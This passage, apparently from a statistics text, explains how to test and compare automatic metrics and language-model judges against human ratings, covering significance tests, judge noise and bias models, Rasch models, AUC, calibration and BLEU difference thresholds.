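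When the test was applied to the metrics in a 2012 machine translation competition, across seven language pairs, only 34% of the metrics significantly outperformed BLEU on a given language pair, and none did so on all of them. For Spanish to English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. Competitions that declare every unbeaten metric a winner can therefore have many winners. One language pair in 2017 had nine, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019).

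The test would also have been useful in the Hanabi study, whose abstract reports that the score of the human–AI team predicts preferences less well than measures such as the diversity of moves. Without the random program, the correlations are 0.203 for the score and 0.301 for the diversity of moves. A test that treats the 410 ratings as independent gives a p-value for the difference of 0.14 if the two measures are uncorrelated and 0.04 if they correlate at 0.5. The evidence for a difference would be weaker still if the test accounted for the repeated programs.

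The Williams test assumes normally distributed scores and independent texts, and it has little power when the correlations are modest. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with deliberately damaged versions that used only a random part of each summary, and the test almost never detected the damage. They attribute this to ROUGE's correlations of about 0.6 for systems and 0.3 for summaries. In a translation competition where the average correlation was 0.9, the test found significant differences between 81 of 231 pairs of metrics, but only 3 after they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6.

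Resampling does not assume normality. In a paired bootstrap, the analyst computes both metrics' correlations on each random draw of texts and systems, then forms a confidence interval from the differences. The same method works for odds ratios, by refitting both regressions on each draw with the scores in standard deviations. Resampling the systems too is important if the summaries come from only a few. Deutsch and colleagues tested 95% intervals for system-level correlations on held-out data. Intervals from resampling only the articles contained the held-out correlation 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 82% to 98% when they resampled both articles and systems.

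A permutation test puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores for each summary with probability one half, and recomputes the difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger difference than the observed one. In the experiment with the damaged ROUGE, this test detected the damage most often, and Deutsch and colleagues recommend it. When they applied it to ten metrics or families of metrics, only BERTScore and QAEval, which is based on answering questions about the summary, beat ROUGE in several settings.

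Held-out log loss suits a logistic regression better, because it scores the predicted probabilities. The likelihood-ratio test can't compare a model that uses only metric A with one that uses only metric B, because the two are not nested. Log loss can, since the analyst can compute each model's loss on every held-out verdict and take the difference. If A's model gives a text a 70% chance of being accepted and B's gives it 60%, and the rater accepts it, the losses are 0.36 and 0.51, so A is better by 0.15. If the rater rejects it, the losses are 1.20 and 0.92, so A is worse by 0.29. The analyst averages the differences within each text and then tests whether their mean across texts is zero. If A's average advantage over 200 texts is 0.010 and the per-text differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error is 0.0057 and the p-value is 0.08.

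### Ten significant metrics

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how little separate p-values help in choosing a metric. Seven language models answered 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. Three specialist physicians rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5, with high agreement (intra-class correlation of 0.85). GPT-4's answers got the best ratings and became the reference texts, which left 150 answers from the other six models. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the physicians' average rating.

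| Metric | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.758 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.727 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3 as judge | 0.608 | <0.001 |
| LLaMA3.3 as judge | 0.596 | <0.001 |
| Gemma3 as judge | 0.552 | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 0.506 | <0.001 |
| BERTScore | 0.406 | <0.001 |
| BLEU | 0.361 | <0.001 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 | <0.001 |
| METEOR | 0.240 | 0.003 |

Every metric's correlation is significant, and all would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. With 150 answers, any correlation above about 0.16 has a p-value under 0.05. Even with more decimal places, the p-values would not be a ranking of the metrics, because they also depend on the number of answers. With the same correlation of 0.24 on 1,500 answers, METEOR's p-value would be below 10⁻²⁰, far smaller than the DeepSeek judge's on 150.

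The main text does not test any metric against another. The Williams test can partly make up for this, although it is only approximate for rank correlations and does not account for the repeated questions. GPT-4's lead over BERTScore is significant however strongly their scores correlate. Its lead over GPT-4o, 0.031, would be significant at the 5% level only if the two judges' scores correlated at about 0.96 or more. The data therefore support preferring the GPT judges to the word-overlap metrics, but not choosing between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

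### Tests that nobody counts

A correction for multiple testing covers only the tests that the analyst counts, so an analyst who tries twenty combinations of metric and settings and reports one needs to count all twenty. ROUGE alone comes in many versions, each with a precision, a recall and a combined score, and BERTScore depends on the choice of neural network. The analyst also chooses the correlation coefficient, the level of grouping, where to cut the rating scale and whether to drop an outlier such as the random Hanabi player.

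When the metric is a language-model judge, the prompt wording can also vary. Zhao and colleagues tested six judges with four prompts, each with and without a reference answer, and reported results for all 48 combinations. Correlations for GPT-4 and GPT-4o ranged from 0.667 to 0.761. The choice mattered more for the open models. The DeepSeek judge's correlation was 0.506 with a reference and 0.183 without.

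Picking the best prompt inflates the estimated correlation even when every prompt works. Suppose eight prompts all have a true correlation of 0.50 with the ratings. On 150 answers, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. If the estimates correlate at 0.8 with one another because the prompts lead to similar grades, the highest of the eight will average about 0.54. If they were independent, it would average about 0.59. A comparison with BLEU, which comes in fewer versions, would then favour the judge partly because more versions of the judge were tried.

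The choice of human ratings can have the same effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) applies the Williams test to 40 dialogues with two sets of human scores. On the first set, a language-model judge's correlation of 0.571 is significantly higher than BLEU's 0.081 (p = 0.012). On the second, the same judge's 0.309 is not significantly higher than BLEU's 0.015 (p = 0.179). The appendix reports both results, though its summary sentence describes the language models' correlations as significantly higher than those of the similarity metrics. If a paper tested both sets but reported only the first, readers would not know about the second test, and the p-value of 0.012 would be too optimistic.

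Splitting the texts protects against this as it does against stepwise selection. The analyst chooses the prompt, the metric version and the rating aspect on one set, then runs the chosen comparison once on the other. The annual translation competitions do something similar. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 evaluation systems in 16 language pairs and lists each team's primary entry separately from its secondary ones. This keeps a team from choosing its best variant after seeing the results, but it still leaves 1,128 pairwise comparisons per language pair. If all 48 systems were equally good, about 56 of those comparisons would be significant at the 5% level.

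## Language models as the metric: judge scores against human ratings

A language model's grade can be used in a logistic regression like any other metric score, but it has problems that BLEU doesn't. It is usually a whole number on a short scale, it can change when the same model grades the same text again, and it may depend more or less on features such as length than people's ratings do.

Treating a 1-to-5 grade as a number means assuming that each step up multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor. Suppose people accept 30% of the texts that a judge grades 3, 50% of those it grades 4 and 55% of those it grades 5. The odds ratio is 2.33 for the step from 3 to 4 and 1.22 for the step from 4 to 5, so a single slope fits neither step well. With enough ratings, the analyst can give each grade its own term.

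### Noise between runs

Let x be the average grade that a judge would give a text over very many runs. A single run gives w = x + u, where u is noise. Among the texts that got a 5 in one run, some were lucky and would average less than 5, and people rate them no better for their luck. Some texts with a 1 were unlucky in the same way. The human ratings therefore differ less between the high and low grades than they would without the noise, and the fitted slope is too small. If the analyst averages m runs, the slope is roughly

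b ≈ λβ, where λ = var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)/m)

λ is the reliability of the averaged grade. The formula is exact for linear regression, but a logistic slope shrinks slightly more because the remaining error adds to the unexplained noise, as an omitted predictor does. The table assumes that x has a standard deviation of 1 grade across texts, a single run deviates from x with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the slope for x is 0.70.

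| Runs averaged | Reliability | Fitted slope | Odds ratio per grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| No noise | 1 | 0.70 | 2.01 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. The odds ratio per standard deviation shrinks less, to 1.75 for a single run, because the noise also widens the spread of the grades.

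Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes it pick the most probable grade every time, so repeated runs agree. But a text with 55% on grade 4 and 45% on grade 3 then always gets a 4, and a text with the opposite split always gets a 3, although the probabilities hardly differ. Weighting the grades by their probabilities, as G-EVAL does, gives 3.55 and 3.45 instead. One pass is enough for this only if the judge grades without writing out its reasoning first. Otherwise the probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote, and the analyst has to sample several versions of that reasoning.

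Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimate a judge's reliability without any human ratings. They keep the temperature at zero and vary the prompt by adding typos, inserting line breaks or swapping in synonyms. They fit a proportional odds model in which the predictor is each text's unknown quality θ, and each version of the prompt has its own slope and thresholds. Reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates, and they require it to be at least 0.7. The measure covers only consistency, so a judge that graded texts purely by their length would be very reliable.

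Averaging a judge's scores over several runs doesn't remove a dependence on length, because the dependence is the same in every run. Detecting it requires human ratings and a model of how the judge's scores differ from them.

### From judge probabilities to a continuous score

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose such a model, called Bridge. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality, which determines the human ratings through a proportional odds model. The judge's grades follow a second proportional odds model with its own thresholds, and the hidden score behind them depends on the same quality:

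judge score = β × human quality + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

The covariates x are measurable features of the response, such as its length. Each γ is how much a feature shifts the judge's score among responses that humans rate equally.

The first of three steps in fitting the model is to get the judge's probability for each grade. For judges from OpenAI's GPT family, Maia Polo and colleagues read the probabilities from the judge's output. For the open models, they sampled 50 answers with written reasoning and counted the grades. They then added a small constant, such as 0.01, to every probability and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. A yes/no judge that answered yes 50 times out of 50 would otherwise have infinite log odds, but a constant of 0.01 brings them to 4.6.

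The second step, which they call the logit trick, turns the probabilities into a continuous score. For a yes/no judge, the score is the log odds of a yes. For longer scales, software fixes the first threshold at 0 and searches for the other thresholds and the scores that best reproduce the judge's probabilities for all responses. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. A response to which the judge gives probabilities of 12%, 26%, 35%, 19% and 8% for grades 1 to 5 then has a score of 2. A response with 6%, 17%, 34%, 28% and 14% has a score of 2.7. The most probable grade is 3 for both, so a single grade would probably not distinguish the two responses, but the score does.

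The third step rearranges the equation so that the unknown human quality stands alone:

human quality = (judge score − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β

This is now an ordinary proportional odds regression of the human ratings on the judge's score and the features. The slope of the judge's score estimates 1/β, and the slope of each feature estimates −γ/β. If the slopes are 0.5 for the judge's score and 0.2 for length, then β is 2 and the γ for length is −0.2/0.5, or −0.4.

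A positive slope for length in the regression means that people rate longer responses higher than the judge's score predicts, and Bridge reports this as a negative γ. A judge with a negative γ can still give longer responses higher scores. In this example, if an extra standard deviation of length goes with a rise of 0.5 in human quality, the judge's score rises by 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6.

### Results for six judges

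Maia Polo and colleagues used two sets of human judgments. In BigGen Bench, people graded four responses to each of 695 prompts, 2,780 in all, on a scale of 1 to 5. The second set was a random sample of 5,000 single-turn queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Each query came with the user's choice or a tie. The six language models that served as judges date from 2024 and 2025.

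They started with 47 features. Most were automatic measures, such as word counts and the number of bold words, and the rest were grades by GPT-4o-mini (one of the six judges) for qualities such as creativity. Software grouped correlated features and replaced each group with its first principal component, the weighted average that captures the most variation in the group. It chose the groups so that no two averages correlated above 0.7. This left 31 features for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena, where each feature is the difference between the two answers' values.

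After a Benjamini–Yekutieli correction at the 10% level, 11 of the 31 features on BigGen Bench and 3 of the 37 on Chatbot Arena had a γ significantly different from zero for at least one judge. The table gives γ per standard deviation for text length on both datasets and for the other two significant features on Chatbot Arena. All values shown have a corrected p-value below 0.05.

| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Creativity, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
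|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

The length coefficient is negative for every judge on both datasets. Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that judges favour short answers more than people do. They note that this contradicts earlier work, which corrects judges' scores for a preference for long answers. They attribute the conflict to the earlier work comparing whole systems, while theirs compares individual responses.

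The finding on creativity is less general. On Chatbot Arena, people reward creative and engaging answers more than the judges do, but on BigGen Bench the coefficients for creativity are slightly positive (0.02 to 0.09) and not significant after the correction. Sentiment shows the collinearity problem again. For GPT-4.1-nano on BigGen Bench, the coefficient is −0.31 for the share of positive wording but +0.24 and +0.27 for two other measures of positive tone in the same regression. The first coefficient alone would suggest that people reward a positive tone more than the judge does, and the other two suggest the reverse.

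Maia Polo and colleagues also split the Chatbot Arena queries into technical and non-technical ones. After the correction, no coefficients were significant for the technical queries. They take this as a sign that the discrepancies arise mainly in subjective content, but warn that the split reduced the sample. The estimates don't support this contrast for length, where GPT-4o-mini's coefficient is −1.03 on technical queries and −1.09 on the others.

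Bridge can also improve a judge's predictions of human verdicts. When its regression was fitted without the features, on only 20 to 320 human judgments, it predicted verdicts on new responses better than the judges' own probabilities did.

### How far to trust the coefficients

Each γ is in units of the judge's own hidden score, so the γs of different judges are hard to compare. A judge whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 has widely spread scores, which makes both its β and its γs large. On the length of Chatbot Arena answers, GPT-4.1-nano's departure from people is almost four times GPT-4.1's (−2.05 against −0.54). The creativity coefficient is 0.59 to 0.68 times the length coefficient for all six judges, which suggests that scale explains most of this gap. Dividing each γ by β, which the tables don't list, would express the discrepancies in units of human quality and make the judges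 easier to compare.

A more serious problem is that the equation for the judge's score has no error term, so it assumes that the judge differs from people only through the listed features. Suppose instead that the judge's score is human quality plus random error of the same variance, and that length has a correlation of 0.5 with human quality but no separate effect on the judge's score. The regression then gives length a positive slope, because length helps to predict the part of quality that the score misses. Bridge's estimate of γ is −0.67, although the true value is 0. We should therefore expect negative length coefficients for any inaccurate judge if people tend to prefer longer answers.

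The simulations in the paper don't rule this out. In one, Maia Polo and colleagues subtracted a count of bold words, headers or lists from a judge's score and refitted the model. The corresponding γ fell by exactly 1 each time, for instance from −0.26 to −1.26, because the subtraction only rearranges the terms of the same regression. In a harder test, they told GPT-4o-mini in the prompt to mark down responses with one of these features. The coefficient for the named feature fell in all three cases, but the instruction about headers lowered the coefficient for lists (−3.06) more than the coefficient for headers (−1.01).

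They also added a curved term to the judge's score to see what happens when the linear equation is wrong. The estimates of γ stayed accurate to within about 0.02 unless the distortion was extreme, while β became unreliable at much smaller distortions. The features in that simulation were unrelated to human quality, so the problem with length couldn't arise.

The paper advises caution about the coefficients if the assumptions are unrealistic or features are omitted. It describes the coefficients as associations, not causal effects, because nobody varied the features experimentally. A direct test of the conclusion about brevity would be to lengthen answers without improving them, then collect new grades from people and judges.

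The standard error formulas also assume independent observations, although each BigGen Bench prompt appears with four responses. Maia Polo and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split for the prediction tests, but they did not adjust the standard errors for this grouping. If two ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for the predictors, and a feature has a correlation of 0.5 within prompts, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.45 and the true standard errors are 20% larger. GPT-4.1's coefficient of −0.12 for positive sentiment, with a corrected p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, would then no longer be significant.

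For the judges with sampled grades, the formula also ignores the sampling noise. The proof justifies this only if the number of samples per response is much larger than the number of responses, but these judges had 50 samples per response and thousands of responses. The effect is probably small if the scores range over several units, because 50 samples give the log odds a standard error of 0.28 at a probability of 50%.

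Finally, all six regressions on a dataset use the same human ratings, so the six judges do not confirm the result independently. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the similar patterns to biases the judges share from similar training, but the shared ratings could produce part of the similarity.

### Judges as raters with a severity

Rasch models treat a judge as one more rater instead of as a predictor. Georg Rasch developed the original model for tests, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use an extended version, the many-facet Rasch model, for summaries:

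log(P(rating = k + 1) / P(rating = k)) = θ − ρ − δ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the severity of the rating aspect (such as fluency) and τₖ the threshold between two neighbouring grades. This is an adjacent-category model in which every summary and every rater has its own parameter. Raising a rater's severity by 0.5 divides the odds of giving a grade rather than the one below it by 1.65.

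A judge's severity matters less when its grade is a predictor in the regression. If a judge always grades one point lower than people do, the regression's thresholds shift to compensate and the slope stays the same. Severity matters a lot when the grade alone decides the outcome, for example when a newspaper publishes every summary graded 4 or better.

Cong and colleagues used the 1,600 machine summaries in SummEval, which eight people had rated on four aspects. They had 17 open language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the same summaries from 1 to 5. They then fitted one statistical model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. The quality estimates from the two fits had a correlation of 0.37.

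They then asked whether both groups found the same summaries hard to rate. For each summary and aspect, they measured residual hardness, the average absolute difference between the actual ratings and those the fitted model predicted. The correlation between residual hardness for people and for language models was only 0.15. Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest language models raised the rank correlation for quality from 0.37 to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its hardness was above the median for that group of raters. For consistency with the source article, 75% of cases were hard for the language models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

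The low correlation for hardness is partly due to measurement error. Each hardness estimate averages three to 17 deviations, so it is noisy, and noise shrinks correlations as it does slopes. If the reliability of hardness were 0.3 in both groups, even a perfect underlying correlation would produce an observed correlation of 0.3. The difference between the aspects is better evidence, because each percentage is based on 1,600 summaries.

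Because Cong and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, their models don't show whether language models are stricter than people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put language models and people on one scale, though for hate speech rather than text quality. They used an existing collection in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. A Rasch model had already estimated comment scores and question difficulties from these human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol held those estimates fixed and estimated the severities of nine language models from their answers about 70 comments. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning here that they labelled comments as hateful more readily.

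Reversing the order of the questions in the prompt made four of the nine models significantly more severe, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84. Sachdeva and Boudol describe the largest effect as making the model roughly half as likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, but this is true of the odds, not the probability.

Rasch models assume that all raters respond equally strongly to quality. A judge that graded at random would therefore still get a severity estimate, and only separate checks of model fit would reveal the problem. A regression with the judge's grade as a predictor would give that grade a slope near zero. Choi and colleagues use a compromise, a model that estimates slopes as well as thresholds.

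### Pooled human labels as the target

Many studies combine several people's ratings of a text into one label, usually the mean or median, before comparing a judge with people. This can make a judge look better than a person when it isn't. Suppose each rating is the text's quality plus an independent error with the same variance as the quality. Two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.50. A judge as accurate as one person has a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six people, because averaging removes much of their error. The judge seems to beat the 0.50 between people by 0.15, but a person compared with the average of the other five would also reach 0.65.

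In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three published tests of language-model judges with this fairer baseline. The tests covered code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' descriptions of their changes). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and compared each judge with a held-out human rater, whose ratings they scored against the median of the remaining raters.

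When GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, its agreement with the median of six people was 0.75. Agreement among the people themselves was 0.69, and a held-out person reached 0.78. On the half of the messages that people disputed most, GPT-4 reached 0.63, the people 0.40 among themselves, and a held-out person 0.57. GPT-4's lead of 0.06 over the held-out person was not significant. Over all texts, the best judge from each original study had lower agreement than the held-out person in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30.

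Selecting disputed texts creates a second distortion. If an analyst picks texts on which people's ratings differ, agreement among those people is low by construction, even where one of them made a mistake. The judge's grades play no part in the selection, so they aren't affected in the same way. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 in rating how completely the summary described the code. He and colleagues then replaced the judge with a held-out person and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That person beat the baseline by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

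Newer judges did not clearly do better. He et al. tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several judging agents. Each agreed with the pooled ratings more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. But alpha counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. A judge that always grades one point below the median would have a low alpha and still predict human ratings very well in a regression with its own thresholds. The newer judges' low alpha values therefore don't measure how informative their grades are.

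Pooling ratings also changes odds ratios. In the invented acceptance model, a step of 0.1 in the metric score multiplies the odds that one rater accepts a text by 1.82. If three raters decide independently and the outcome is their majority verdict, the step from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 2.48, because the majority vote removes some of the raters' noise. The increase in the odds ratio would be smaller in real data, where raters agree for reasons that the metric misses. Two studies of the same judge and the same raters can report different odds ratios just because one pooled the ratings, so a report should state whether its outcome is one person's verdict or a panel's.

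The held-out baseline also works with regression. The analyst fits one model that predicts a person's verdict from the judge's grade and another that predicts it from a second person's rating of the same text, then compares the two models' log loss on held-out texts. If the losses are about equal, the judge's grade predicts that person's verdict about as well as another person's rating does.

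## From a significant odds ratio to a usable metric

In the sample report on 600 ratings, an increase of 0.1 in the metric score multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.82, with a p-value of about 1 in 100 million. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected summary from those ratings, the accepted summary has the higher score only 47% of the time. The rejected one scores higher 21% of the time, and the rest are ties. The association is clear, but an editor who chose summaries by this metric would often choose badly.

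### How often a good text outscores a bad one

To use a metric for decisions, an editor sets a cut-off and publishes every text that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of good texts that get through, and the false positive rate is the share of bad texts that do. Lowering the cut-off raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible cut-off. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random good text outscores a random bad one, with ties counted as half. A useless metric has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUC for the 600 ratings is 0.63.

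Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula that links the AUC to the odds ratio. If the scores of good and bad texts both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, then

AUC = Φ(σβ / √2)

Here β is the logistic slope, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The within-group standard deviation, σ, is the spread of scores among good texts alone or bad texts alone, which is a little smaller than the spread of all scores together. The product σβ is the log of the odds ratio for an increase of σ in the score. The last column of the table follows from the same assumptions.

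| Odds ratio per within-group standard deviation | AUC | Good texts let through when 10% of bad texts get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 85% |

The formula also works reasonably well on real data. Among 9,298 heart attack patients, age predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759, and the formula gave 0.790. For a risk score that combined age with about thirty other measurements, the AUC was 0.853 and the formula gave 0.855.

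Medical researchers have long warned against judging a predictor by its odds ratio. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005) point out in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio* that a yes/no test with an odds ratio of 3, which epidemiologists would call a strong association, detects only 25% of the sick if it wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. They also show that a predictor with a significant coefficient in a joint model can add little. In data on two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, the second marker had an odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002) after adjustment for the first. At a false positive rate of 5%, the first marker alone detected 68% of the cancers and the two together detected 71%.

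*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* reports both kinds of result. Professional copy-editors marked seven kinds of fault, such as irrelevance or poor structure, in news articles and answers to questions. All seven significantly predicted whether an editor called the text slop, even after a Bonferroni correction. But a logistic regression on automatic measurements of the texts reached an AUC of 0.64 at best, and another linear method reached 0.68. The faults had an advantage over the automatic measurements because the same editors marked the faults and gave the verdicts. The verdicts were also hard to predict because the editors agreed so little. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors.

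### Calibration and the choice of a cut-off

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An editor who wants nine in ten published summaries to be acceptable also needs the predicted probabilities to be right. A model is calibrated if people accept about 70% of the texts it gives a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other probability. A model that gives every text the average acceptance rate is calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Tripling all the log odds of a calibrated model with a high AUC ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged.

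The analyst has to check calibration on held-out ratings, because maximum likelihood forces the average prediction to match the average verdict in the data used for fitting. The usual check is a second logistic regression that predicts the held-out verdicts from the model's predicted log odds alone. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

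Platt scaling uses this regression as a repair. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities, and it suits a language-model judge equally well:

log odds of human acceptance = a + b × (judge's log odds)

Suppose the fit gives a = −0.4 and b = 0.5. The correction then changes the judge's predicted chance of acceptance from 95% to 75%, from 80% to 57%, from 50% to 40%, and from 20% to 25%. This judge is too lenient and overconfident. The correction has only two parameters, so a few hundred human ratings can be enough, but it is inaccurate if the true relation is not S-shaped. Isotonic regression, the main alternative, fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. It is more flexible but needs more data.

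Neither method helps if a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ratings. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled about 35% as slop. Changing the cut-off would fix that difference, but the editors agreed with only 38% of GPT-5's slop labels, hardly better than the roughly 35% expected from flagging texts at random.

Precision is the share of flagged or published texts that were correctly flagged or published. Unlike the AUC, it depends on how common good texts are. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 summaries are good and the metric has an odds ratio of 2 per within-group standard deviation. With a cut-off that 10% of the bad summaries pass, we publish 139 good ones and 50 bad ones. The precision is 74%, and 361 good summaries are rejected. If only 100 of the 1,000 are good, we publish 28 good ones and 90 bad ones with the same cut-off.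 The precision falls to 24%, while the AUC stays at 0.69.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the newspaper can set the cut-off by comparing how bad the two errors are. If publishing a bad summary is four times as bad as discarding a good one, the newspaper should publish when the probability of acceptance is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. On the invented curve with log odds −3 + 6s, an 80% probability corresponds to a metric score of about 0.73.

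### Score differences between translation systems

Machine translation researchers mostly use metrics to compare whole systems, and many treat a gain of 2 BLEU points (on a 0–100 scale) as a real improvement. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023), in *Beyond Correlation*, tested this rule on the annual translation competitions of 2019 to 2022. They ran a t-test on the human ratings for each pair of systems that had at least 250 human-rated sentences in common, then used isotonic regression to estimate the probability of a significant difference in human ratings from the difference in metric scores.

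A difference of 2 BLEU points gave a 56% chance that the difference in human ratings was significant. Five points gave 70% and ten points 91%. The BLEU difference needed for an 80% chance varied widely between subsets of the data.

| Subset | BLEU difference for an 80% chance |
|---|---|
| All translations | 5.5 |
| Into English | 8.0 |
| Into Chinese or Japanese | 8.0 |
| Into twelve other languages, such as German and Czech | 3.6 |
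| News (2022 only) | 10 |
| Social media (2022 only) | 12 |
| Online shopping (2022 only) | 23 |
| Conversation (2022 only) | 22 |

Newer metrics have the same problem. For COMET-22, a neural network trained on human ratings, the 80% cut-off was 0.33 for translations into English and 0.07 for the twelve other languages. The cut-off varied much less across domains, from 0.11 to 0.18.

Because significance depends on sample size, a subset with fewer rated sentences will need a larger BLEU difference even if BLEU works equally well there. This may explain part of the variation in the table. The 2-point rule fails regardless, because researchers applied it whatever the size of the human evaluation.

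*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2024 competition for translation metrics, repeated the analysis with professional translators and trained raters, who marked individual errors. The BLEU difference needed for an 80% chance that people would notice was 5.4 for English to German, 11 for English to Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese to Chinese. For COMET-22, the differences were 0.018, 0.017 and 0.021, close enough that a single threshold might have worked for all three. In a second analysis, an English to German difference of 0.97 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant in BLEU. That is less than a fifth of the difference needed for people to notice, so a significance test on the metric itself can't replace human ratings.

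Freitag and colleagues also left out one system at a time, refitted the regression and checked its precision on the pairs that involved the missing system. They call the cut-offs reliable for most metrics, but precision on these pairs ranged from 50% to 100% for COMET-22 in English to German, and from 0% to 100% for BLEU in English to Spanish. The Spanish comparison has 15 entries, so each missing system appears in at most 14 pairs, and only some of those exceed the cut-off. The extremes are therefore partly noise. But a new system is also absent from the data used to fit the regression, so someone evaluating it can't know in advance where in the range the cut-off's precision will fall.

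Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked an easier question, which was how often the metric and people prefer the same system, whether or not the human difference is significant. They used 6,530 pairs of systems from Microsoft's own evaluations in 94 languages and fitted a logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling:

agreement = c / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here x is the difference in metric scores, k is the steepness and c is the highest agreement that the metric can reach. For BLEU, 80% agreement required a difference of 2.34 points, and no difference was large enough for 90%. CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no reference translation, reached 90% at 0.85 points. The curve is unreliable for small differences. At x = 0 it equals c/2, so for BLEU it predicts less than 45% agreement when two systems have equal scores, below the 50% expected by chance.

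All these cut-offs are out of date because they reflect the systems and raters of 2019 to 2024. Anyone with human ratings of recent systems can still use the method to refit the curve.

### Why a fitted slope may not carry over

A logistic model describes the texts, systems and raters in its data. Its simplest failure is on a new system whose merits or faults the metric doesn't capture. In the mixed model from the section on repeated ratings, each system's intercept deviates from the average. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a summary with a score of 0.5 that has a 50% chance of acceptance for an average system could plausibly have a chance anywhere from 27% to 73% for a new one, even if the analyst knew α and β exactly. A random split of the texts can't reveal this, because every system appears in both halves. The analyst has to hold out whole systems, as Freitag and colleagues did, or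 whole domains.

Kocmi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. When they compared successive versions of one system, a gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with human preference about 90% of the time. Between unrelated systems, the same gain agreed about 55% of the time. They also used the curves fitted to Microsoft's data to predict agreement from the score differences of 1,414 system pairs in the 2022 and 2023 competitions. The overall trend held, but one version of COMET agreed with people more often than predicted, and an older version that works without references agreed much less often.

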